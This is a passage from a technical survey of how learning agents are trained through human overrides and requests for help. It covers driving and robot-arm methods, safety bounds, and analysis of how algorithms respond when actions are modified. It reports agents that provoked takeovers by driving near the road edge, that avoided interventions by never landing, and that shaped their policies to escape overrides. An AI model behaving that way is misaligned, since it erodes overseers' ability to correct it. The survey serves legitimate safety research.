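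A more serious problem for safety is that the value rule treats danger like any other loss of points. Suppose a crash loses 20 points and the threshold is 1.2, as it was in the driving experiments. An action that adds a 5% risk of a crash loses one point on average, so the rule allows it. With a larger crash penalty, the rule would block this action but still allow actions with some smaller risk.

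The paper's bound on safety violations reflects this. If the reward subtracts $w$ points per violation, the expected number of violations satisfies

$$C(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \le C(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) + \frac{(1-b)\,\varepsilon}{w(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{teacher}})}{w}$$

where $J$ counts only the ordinary reward. The last term grows as the pair outperforms the teacher. With $w = 10$, the numbers used above and a return 20 points higher than the teacher's, the pair could have 2.8 more violations than the teacher and still satisfy the bound. The value rule is therefore a good way to use a mediocre teacher, but a task with a hard safety limit still needs a shield or a backup controller.

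### The student asks for help

If the student can tell when it needs help, nobody has to watch it all the time. The usual approach trains several copies of the student and asks for help when their proposed actions differ too much:

$$\text{ask if } \operatorname{Var}(a_{\text{student}}) > \varepsilon$$

However, disagreement between copies can be a misleading sign of danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows two failures from a driving simulator. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and the student needed help, but the copies agreed with each other, so no request was sent. In the other, a more experienced student was handling a bend correctly, but the fixed threshold still triggered a request.

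Their own method trains a network $Q^I(s,a)$ to predict whether the expert would want to intervene. The target is −1 for actions the expert took and +1 for student actions that clearly differ from the expert's in the same state. As the student improves, fewer of its actions count as different and the predictions fall. A high value at a mistake also raises the values of the steps before it. With a discount of 0.99, a value of 1 becomes about 0.90 ten steps earlier, so the student can ask for help before it makes the mistake.

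The student asks the expert to take over when the current state's value is among the highest 5% in the student's recent experience. The expert then keeps control until the student's proposed action is close enough to its own. Because the threshold is relative, some states will always be above it, so the student may keep asking for help however good it becomes. A better student should still get control back sooner.

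In the main test, each method could use the expert's attention for 2,000 steps. When the expert decides when to intervene, every step counts, because the expert has to watch. When the student asks, only the steps under the expert's control count. Afterwards the students drove alone:

| Method | Who starts an override | Steps driven by the expert | Total steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
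| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Student, if uncertain | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Student, if uncertain | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Student, if its predicted need is high | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert had a success rate of 84%. In a small grid world with doors between the rooms, the adaptive method reached 63%, compared with 42% for Thrifty-DAgger, and used a fifth as many expert steps. When Cai and colleagues stopped the network from passing values back in time, success in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%, so anticipation seems important to the method.

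The expert in all these tests was a neural network that could take over instantly. At five steps per second, the ten-step warning in the example above would give a human driver two seconds, less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test with people and that they assume the expert always acts correctly.

### Stepping in when a robot is stuck

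On a robot arm, much of the human's work has nothing to do with danger. The robot hovers over a slot or keeps regrasping a towel, and eventually somebody moves it along. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the robot-arm system by Lin and colleagues, has a rule for such cases. A network estimates the value $V_t$ of the present situation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means success. The system then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

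$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\bigr]$$

$K$ is the number of steps it looks back, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. Suppose the expected gain is 0.02 per step, $K$ is 3 and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9. A robot that has been stuck at a value of 0.3 for three steps gets a score of

$$0.7 \times 0.02 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) \approx 0.038$$

If the value had risen by 0.02 at every step, the score would be 0. If the value were stuck at 0.9, close to success, the score would be only about 0.005. Looking at several steps matters because a robot often has to pass through a low-value state, for example when it lets go of an object to get a better grip.

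When the score is high enough, an automatic teacher takes over. It searches its records for a similar failure, finds a better state that the robot reached later in that run, and steers the robot towards it. The human steps in only if this doesn't work.

The team tested the system on five tasks: picking up a toy eggplant among other objects, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. These are the averages:

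| Method | Success rate | Steps controlled by a human during training |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 20 demonstrations, no further learning | 54% | – |
| Human makes all corrections | 81% | 34.3% |
| Program predicts failures and recovers from them | 77% | 24.6% |
| *UniIntervene* | 88% | 14.6% |

Human intervention fell by 57% compared with a system in which the human made all the corrections. On the memory module task, where a near miss looks almost the same as a success and failures are hard for a program to predict, it fell from 32.3% to 12.1% of steps. The evidence for a higher success rate is weaker, since each method had only 20 attempts per task and the difference between 88 and 81 successes out of 100 could be chance. The intervention rate also excludes the automatic teacher's corrections, so the student may have needed as much help overall as before.

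In a smaller test on two of the tasks, human intervention rose from 11.1% to 16.9% and the success rate fell from 95% to 85% when the system could not use the trend over several steps.

This kind of rule cannot replace a safety rule. A robot arm that moves quickly towards its goal may show excellent progress until it hits someone's hand. Deng and colleagues keep a human present for rare and unsafe failures.

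### Why occasional questions may not be enough

None of these experiments shows whether a student could ever be sure of asking at the right moments. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this question mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, the student faces a situation $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps and either acts or asks a *mentor*, a teacher who steps in only on request and shows the right action before anything happens. Each action has some probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the student never learns this probability.

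The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The student's *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \text{student's action})$$

Ideally, as runs get longer, this regret and the share of steps on which the student asks for help would both approach zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which the student asks goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, so there are environments in which the student almost certainly does not survive even though the mentor always does.

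To see why, suppose all situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, at most 1 in 20,000 and on average 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section can't be used to work out the safe action in another.

Suppose the student takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 of them wrong. Its chance of survival is then roughly

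$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-11.25}$$

or about 1 in 77,000.

With 10,000 questions, one per section, the student would be safe here while asking on only 1% of steps. But for any such number of questions, there is another environment with more sections. The sections can't be arbitrarily small, because similar situations must carry similar risks, so a wrong guess in a very narrow section would do almost no harm. The proof uses far more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than steps.

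### What makes asking work

The impossible environment already satisfies one helpful assumption, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call *local generalization*. It says that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi_{\text{mentor}}(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi_{\text{mentor}}(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the extra risk in situation $x$ of taking the action the mentor took in situation $x'$. The right side is a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

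The dilemma disappears if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, policies of the form "brake if the gap is below $c$ metres" have a VC dimension of 1. Some of them brake at a gap of 30 m and some don't, but none brakes at 50 m and holds its speed at 30 m, and the same is true of any two gaps. In the environment with 10,000 independent sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the sections get narrower.

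A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are spread out, so that no tiny group of them comes up too often. If an opponent can choose every situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. Even the simple braking policies fail this condition when the gap can take any value.

Under either version, a student can succeed by doing two things. First, it keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagreed with the mentor's answer, which limits how often it makes a mistake. Second, before taking the action a candidate recommends, it finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks the mentor if that situation is too far from the current one. Local generalization then limits how dangerous any remaining mistake can be.

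The only goal in this model is to avoid catastrophe, which a student could do by standing still if the mentor did the same. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with rewards and irreversible mistakes. It compares the student with a mentor that starts from the same state and then follows its own path. A student that wrecks its car on the first step is therefore judged against all the reward the mentor goes on to collect.

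The same method provably makes both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the student asks the mentor a question go to zero. The proof requires local generalization to apply to outcomes too, so that the mentor's action in one state leads to similar outcomes when the student takes it in a similar state. The student can then stay close to the path the mentor would have taken.

### How strong the assumptions are

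The guarantee is very slow to take effect when a situation has many dimensions. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constant factors, this is the share of a million steps on which the student would have to ask:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

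If the student receives 10 numbers at each step, it would take $10^{22}$ steps to bring the share of steps on which it asks for help down to 10%. The driving student in Cai and colleagues' work receives 259 numbers at each step. A more compact description or an initial set of recorded examples could help, but Plaut and colleagues describe their own bounds as only barely better than asking all the time.

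Local generalization is a modest assumption in many cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots would have to count as very different. The student needs a perfect measure of how far its current situation is from those it has already asked about, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes situations similar.

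This assumption is hard for a camera system to satisfy. Two images of a road can be almost identical except for a few dark pixels that show a child between parked cars. If the system counts them as similar, the student will drive on without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare the assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Cai and colleagues note that measures based on the nearest past example work poorly when observations have many dimensions. Without the assumption, however, catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even with a learnable mentor.

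The mentor also has to be available at every step and answer before the student acts. Since the theorems compare the student with the mentor, a student with a reckless mentor may end up just as reckless.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) replaces distance with a Bayesian measure of uncertainty. Its agent starts with a very broad range of hypotheses about the world and hands control to a trusted mentor when pursuing reward looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches that of the best mentor. It also proves that the agent, when acting on its own, will not cause any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it. This guarantee could cover dangers nobody has listed in advance, but the method still lacks a version that a computer can run.

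If no teacher is available, a student may still be able to do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) shows that this can work when the student learns only where a mistake could not be catastrophic. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the student has no safe place to start learning, and no method can make its average loss go to zero. Doing nothing must also be safe, which it isn't for a car already moving towards a queue of traffic.

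## What an override tells the student

Suppose the student is driving at 20 m/s towards a queue of traffic and proposes to keep its speed. When the gap is 50 m, the human driver takes over and brakes. The car needs 40 m to stop, so the driver acted half a second before it would have been too late. The student records the gap, the speed, its own proposal and the driver's action, and must change its policy accordingly.

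How the policy should change depends on what the override meant. The driver may have shown the student the right action for a gap of 50 m, or may only have signalled that something had gone wrong. Researchers have built learning rules on five interpretations, and the student learns something different from the same override under each.

### An action to copy

The simplest assumption is that the driver did the right thing and the student should do the same in that state. The learning rule, called behaviour cloning, minimises the average of

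$$-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)$$

over the steps on which the human was in control. If the student gives braking a probability of 0.1 at a gap of 50 m, this quantity is 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers it to 0.1.

HG-DAgger, the best-known method of human-gated imitation learning, works this way. Its corrections are more useful than ordinary demonstrations because they begin in states the student got into by itself. A student that only copies recorded drives makes small errors that lead it into states the recordings do not contain, and there it makes larger errors. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length, and that corrections in the student's own states reduce this to linear growth.

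The assumption fails when the correction is poor or late. Luo and colleagues describe such a case, in which a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. In our example, the student that copies the teacher learns to brake at 50 m, but not whether it should have slowed down at 80 m.

Copying can even make a student worse, as it did in the *ROVE* experiments. In *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a robot plugged in a phone charger in 90% of attempts before training with DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections, and in only 63% afterwards.

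### A mistake to avoid

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, so RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues, has the student learn from when the teacher overrides. The student receives a reward of −1 for the step just before an override and 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. The teacher's actions also go into the training data, but the student does not have to copy them.

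If the car takes ten steps per second, the step before the override was at a gap of 52 m, so keeping its speed there earns −1. The penalty spreads backwards through the action values. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is about −0.90 ten steps earlier, at 72 m, and −0.61 fifty steps earlier, at 152 m. The student can avoid the penalty by slowing down anywhere on the approach, so it may learn to brake earlier than the driver did.

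RLIF assumes that the teacher is more likely to step in when the student's action is bad. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with teachers that had one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging the student. These teachers usually stepped in when their own action looked clearly better than the student's. The table shows results for the weakest teachers, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

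| Simulated task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random overrides | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The students also started with a small amount of recorded data. Simply copying recorded data scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks, so the improvement on the pen task is smaller than it looks. Overriding at random gave much worse results on all three tasks, which supports the assumption that the timing of an override carries information.

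Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, it succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

The method fails if the student can avoid overrides without doing the task. A driver who intervenes only to prevent collisions will never override a car that stays parked. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a landing task in which a student trained with RLIF avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, while one trained with another method, RIFT, learned to land. A teacher can also override the student for making no progress, but then has to watch for every way of failing at the task.

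### A better and a worse action

An override can also rank two actions: at a gap of 50 m, braking is better than keeping speed. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train a value function that reflects such rankings instead of a task reward. On each overridden step, the training lowers

$$Q(s, a_{\text{student}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{human}})$$

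so the human's action gains value and the rejected one loses it. The assumption is that the human's action is the better of the two.

A later method, Proxy Value Propagation, gives the two actions fixed targets of −1 and +1. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe the method, which dates from 2023. Steps without an override have no target of their own, so they take their value from whatever follows:

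$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

In our example, braking at 50 m gets +1 and keeping speed there gets −1. Keeping speed at 52 m is worth 0.99, because it leads to the state at 50 m, where the best action is worth +1. RLIF gave that same step −1. The student therefore learns to arrive at 50 m at full speed and brake there, as the driver did. If the driver had braked too late to stop, the student would learn that too. Peng, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that poor human actions damage learning.

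High values around takeovers can also tempt the student to provoke them by driving at the edge of the road, as it did under Expert Guided Policy Optimization when nothing limited overrides. The same happened when Li and colleagues removed the part of their objective that discourages takeovers. Their full method charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$1 - \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two actions, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the student presses the accelerator slightly to hold its speed and the driver brakes, the actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2, the maximum. If the student brakes far too gently, the cost is 0, because the formula ignores the size of the action. A constant cost of 1 worked even worse: the student learned not to move at all. Li and colleagues blame late overrides, which can penalise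 an action that was already correct.

The student trained in a driving simulator with one person at a steering wheel. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the human drove 8,316. On new roads, the student reached its destination in 83% of drives, compared with 98% for the human. An ordinary reinforcement learner did about as well (82%), but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 safety violations during training, compared with 30 when the human was supervising.

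Five human students aged 20 to 30 supervised the training for Proxy Value Propagation in several simulators. In a driving test with keyboard control, the student succeeded in 86% of drives after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of them driven by people. Without the rule that spreads values to other steps, it succeeded in 22%. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applies the method to two physical robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. Its version, PVP4Real, adds behaviour cloning to the value rule. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor using colour and depth images while people walked around it. In the other, each robot had to follow a person through an empty car park. Training took 2,000 steps, or about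 seven minutes of human supervision, and finished within 15 minutes.

These are some of the success rates over 20 trials each, compared with a student that copied about 2,000 steps of demonstrations:

| Test | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 100% | 25% |
| Corridor: avoid static obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Corridor: avoid a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Corridor: stop for a person who appears suddenly | 100% | 60% |
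| Delivery robot: stop when the person it follows stops | 85% | 45% |
| Four-legged robot: follow a sharp turn | 100% | 0% |

The team never demonstrated the sharp turn during training. The results show that people can teach a real robot quickly. But plain copying was the only baseline on the physical robots, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the ranking and how much from correcting the robot as it moves.

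### A preference about the next second

If the student chooses to keep its speed when it is at 50 m, it will probably choose the same at 48 m. The driver has already taken over by then, so the student never reaches 48 m and receives no correction there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) therefore extends each override to states the student would have reached.

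A simple model of the car's motion predicts where the proposed action would lead over the next second, or ten steps. The person sees this path on the screen and can take over before the car gets into trouble. For an override, the method assumes that the human's action would also be better than the student's in the first $L$ predicted states. In each such state $\tilde{s}$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_{\text{human}} \mid \tilde{s})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_{\text{student}} \mid \tilde{s})}\right)$$

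where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 1.61 when the student is four times as likely to keep its speed as to brake, and 0.22 when it is four times as likely to brake. The student also copies the human's actions in the states where the human actually took them.

With $L = 4$, the override at 50 m also teaches the student to brake at 48, 46, 44 and 42 m, where the car can still stop in time. With $L = 10$, the last predicted gap is 30 m, where braking can no longer prevent a collision and a driver might swerve instead, so the label "brake" may be wrong. In the driving tests, performance was best at $L = 4$ and fell at larger values.

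Five university students supervised the training in a simulator. After 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, the student succeeded in 76% of drives on new roads. This was more than with any earlier method, but the earlier methods' results vary a great deal between studies:

| | Li and colleagues | Peng, Mo and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control device | Steering wheel | Keyboard | Gamepad |
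| Total steps | 30,000 to 50,000 | 40,000 to 51,000 | 10,000 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression (copying with extra weight on corrections) | 64% | 47% | 23% |
| Human-AI Copilot Optimization | 83% | 14% | 11% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | – | 86% | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | – | – | 76% |

The short training in the last column explains part of the variation, but not why Human-AI Copilot Optimization fell from 83% to 14% between the first two studies, since it trained for more steps in the second. The control device and the people supervising may matter as much as the learning rule, so readers should be cautious about ranking methods from one such study.

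Cai and colleagues also used trained policies as teachers, all with the same takeover rule, which makes the comparison cleaner. In the driving task, Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while Proxy Value Propagation reached 56% after 10,000. On a simulated robot arm, Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% at wiping a table and 51% at fitting a metal ring over a cylinder, compared with 58% and 35% for Proxy Value Propagation.

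*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a newer system that shows the operator a preview of the robot's planned motion in the physical workspace. After a takeover, the system compares the plan it did not carry out with the correction the human made from the same starting position, so it does not have to guess what the human would do in later states.

### A constraint with some slack

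People do not correct every part of an action with the same care. Several drivers approaching the queue might brake almost equally hard but steer slightly differently. Zhao and colleagues base their method, BEE, on the assumption that the student should follow people closely where their corrections agree and has more freedom where they vary.

The student in BEE is a small network that adjusts the proposals of a fixed vision-language-action model. A second network, the correction model, predicts how a human would correct each proposal. For every component $i$ of the action, it gives an expected corrected value $\hat{a}_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$. The student then tries to maximise a task reward while staying close to the original proposal and satisfying

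$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the number of components. In the phone-charging task, $\varepsilon$ was 0.3.

The single override at 50 m has no spread, so this interpretation also needs corrections from similar situations. Suppose that in those situations drivers braked at 4.5 m/s² on average, with a spread of 0.5, and steered 0 degrees on average, with a spread of 2 degrees. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a student that keeps the wheel straight may brake at anything from 4.1 to 4.9 m/s², and a student that brakes at exactly 4.5 m/s² may steer up to about 1.5 degrees to either side.

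In the phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections was about three times as large for some of the robot arm's seven joints as for others. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) found a similar pattern in other tasks, where two or three directions of movement accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections to a seven-joint arm.

Drivers can agree on a correction that is wrong. If every driver brakes too late, the constraint will hold the student tightly to late braking. If half of the drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the average correction is to drive straight at it. The large spread loosens the constraint, but the constraint is still centred on the worst action available. Zhao and colleagues warn that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse. The student also kept violating the constraint on some steps throughout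 training, so the constraint is not a safety filter.

They tested BEE on three tasks with a real robot and one in simulation. Each method had 90 episodes per real task and 45 in simulation, followed by 60 test runs per task. RL Token also learns from human corrections, while DSRL has no way to use them:

| Task | Before learning | BEE | RL Token | DSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 58% | 93% |
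| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 85% | 22% | 13% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 90% | 73% | 32% |
| Place a bowl (simulation) | 28% | 90% | 77% | 30% |
| Average | 38.8% | 91.2% | 57.5% | 42.1% |

The operator controlled 30.5% of training steps with BEE and 49% with RL Token. Part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster, since RL Token reached 97% on the phone charger with about three times as much data. The results also depend partly on a task reward, which the methods described above mostly learn without. A version of BEE with a single limit for the whole action did equally well on the charger but far worse on the snack packet, which is the best evidence that limiting each component separately helps.

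### When the teacher does nothing

Most steps pass without an override, and the methods treat them very differently:

| Method | What a step without an override contributes |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Nothing, because the method discards it |
| RLIF | A reward of 0, the highest possible |
| Proxy Value Propagation | A value that depends on the steps after it |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Nothing, because there is no pair of actions to compare |
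| BEE | Experience for learning the task reward, but nothing for the correction model |

RLIF treats the absence of an override as full approval. Peng, Mo and colleagues also regard actions without an override as matching human preferences, although their rule gives those actions no positive label. In BEE, the correction model learns only from corrected steps, so it has no examples of proposals the human accepted. The constraint still applies in states where the human would accept the proposal.

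In our example, the driver did not override the student when it kept its speed at 60 m and again at 55 m. The driver may have approved, or may have thought there was still time to see whether the student would brake. The driver may also have been slow to react or not looking.

The more bad actions the teacher catches, the more the student learns when the teacher doesn't override. Suppose 5% of the student's actions are bad, and the teacher overrides 80% of those and 1% of the good ones. An action that the teacher doesn't override then has about a 1% probability of being bad. If the teacher catches only 20% of the bad actions, that probability is about 4%, which is close to the original 5%, so the student learns very little.

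Peng, Mo and colleagues include missed overrides in their safety bound. The expected number of undesired actions during training, discounted like a return, is at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the rate at which the human lets an undesired action through, $\epsilon$ is the highest rate at which the human's own actions are undesired in any state, and $\psi$ is the share of steps with an override. If both error rates are 1%, the human overrides 30% of steps, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1.3, of which missed overrides account for 1.0.

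Even an attentive person does not judge each action separately. *Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, and that the value of the robot's action relative to the best one was almost the same whether or not they intervened. The student can therefore learn little about an action from a single step without an intervention, though it may learn more from a long stretch without one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* points out that people may also be strict where a mistake would be dangerous and lenient elsewhere.

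The steps just before a takeover, when the teacher has not yet intervened, are especially misleading if the student counts them as approved. *When, Where, and What to Correct* trained two detectors to recognise when a robot needs correction. The one trained on steps where a human was correcting the robot did not respond in any of ten runs where the robot acted alone. The one trained on the steps before the takeovers responded in all ten, though it found only 17 of 36 new takeovers in one task.

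*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses data from both before and after the human takes over. Comparing the human's correction with the behaviour it replaced worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal, while comparing states from before the takeover worked well for predicting when the person would intervene.

### Whether the student can surpass its teacher

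A student trained only to copy its teacher is not rewarded for doing better. The ranking methods have a similar limit. In Proxy Value Propagation, no target is higher than the +1 for the human's action, so the student cannot get a higher target for discovering a better action. The student in the keyboard test succeeded in 86% of drives, compared with 97% for the human demonstrations. Li and colleagues' student also learned to drive slowly and give way often, because people usually slow the car down to rescue it.

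Predictive Preference Learning bounds how far the student's return can fall below the human's. The student could still do better than the human, but the method gives it no information beyond the teacher's about how to do so. In the tests, the student did worse than its teachers. Its success rate was 76% when people taught it, compared with their 95%, and 80% when the trained driving policy taught it, compared with the policy's 83%.

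RLIF gives the student more room to surpass its teacher, because the teacher can judge well even if it acts badly. A passenger who can't drive may still notice that the driver is too close to the car in front. In simulation, students surpassed weak teachers by a wide margin on all three tasks when the overrides reflected good judgement. With random overrides, students surpassed them on only two tasks, and by a smaller margin. Performance also fell when Luo and colleagues made the value function behind the teachers' judgement less accurate.

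Luo and colleagues also state a theorem that the student ends up close to the better of two policies, the one the teacher acts with and the one its judgement is based on. The theorem is too strong as written, and the experiments are better evidence. The theorem assumes that the teacher's own policy already avoids overrides as well as possible, so a student that copies a bad teacher exactly has nothing left to learn from the penalty.

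BEE's student has its own task reward and can use it wherever human corrections vary, so it could in principle find a better way to align the cloth than the operator did. The published comparison is with other learning methods, so it does not show whether this happened.

### The reason behind the override

The driver may have braked at 50 m because the car was running out of stopping distance or because passengers dislike sudden braking, and the recorded action is the same in both cases. At 10 m/s the car needs only 10 m to stop, so the student could continue for much longer if the reason was stopping distance.

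*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) asks people to describe what their correction was for, such as keeping a mug upright while putting it down. A vision-language model turns the description and the recorded movements into a cost and a condition for when it applies. The system checks both against all the recorded corrections of the same type, then uses the cost to choose between candidate actions from the robot's original policy.

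With five to eight corrections per task, real robots averaged 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also carried over to new objects and scenes. A short explanation can therefore make a few overrides more useful, if the person knows why they stepped in and has time to explain.

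## How being overridden changes what the student learns

RLIF, BEE and similar methods have a rule for learning from overrides. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms don't, but overrides still affect what they learn, because the executed action sometimes differs from the one the student proposed.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a short route with a reward of 10 and a long route with a reward of 7. The short route crosses a yard, where half the time a supervisor stops the robot and ends the trip with a reward of 0. Without discounting, the short route gives an average reward of 5, so the long one is better. A student that compares its average rewards on the two routes will learn this. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, can instead value the short route at 10 and keep choosing it.

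Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out why algorithms differ in this way. Their model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*, adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This function gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the student's policy is $\pi$. It equals $\pi(a \mid s)$ when there is no teacher, and the mixed policy of student and teacher when there is one. If the robot always proposes to cross the yard, the function with a teacher is 0.5 for crossing and 0.5 for stopping.

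Because the function depends on the whole policy, the model can also describe a supervisor who checks how the student would behave in other states before letting it act. It also covers changes that no teacher makes, such as damage to a robot's motors.

### Four ways to value a route

After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for the executed action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

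where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum is over all actions, including those the teacher might override. Whenever the robot actually crosses the yard it earns 10, and whenever it stops it earns 0. The best action in the yard is therefore worth 10, and so is the route that leads there.

The function $P_A$ does not appear in this formula. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values it would learn without overrides, as long as the system executes every action in every state infinitely often.

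A shield can easily break that condition. If it always blocks an action in some state, the student never gets data on that action there, even through random exploration, because the shield blocks exploratory attempts too. The student may then keep proposing the action indefinitely because its initial estimate of the action's value was too high. The theorem therefore suits occasional overrides, like those in the yard, better than permanent prohibitions.

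*Sarsa* is an on-policy relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

With a teacher present, $a'$ can be chosen in two ways. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the student's own policy, so a student that always proposes to cross values the yard at 10, as in Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the system executed, which is crossing half the time and stopping the other half, so the student values the short route at 5 and takes the long one.

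Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores overrides. It is a counterexample to researchers' earlier suspicion that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy ones adapt to them.

The remaining approach is to maximise reward directly. Evolution strategies, for example, try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. They make no assumptions about how an action leads to its result, so the teacher's behaviour influences which policies they favour in the same way as anything else that affects total reward.

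In the example so far, Empirical Sarsa and a direct reward maximiser make the same choice. They differ if the robot can also cross the yard slowly, which pays 8 and never leads the supervisor to stop it:

| Algorithm | Route | Plan for the yard | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Short | Cross fast | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Long | Cross fast | 7 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Short | Cross slowly | 8 |

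Empirical Sarsa compares actions in the yard by what they earn once executed, so crossing fast (10) looks better than crossing slowly (8). It then correctly predicts that a robot that plans to cross fast will be stopped half the time, so it avoids the yard. It accounts for future overrides but ignores how an override would affect the action it is choosing now.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. A student with an *adversarial state incentive* prefers states where overrides restrict it less. A student with an *adversarial policy incentive* shapes its policy to avoid triggering overrides. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, direct reward maximisation has both, and the other two algorithms have neither.

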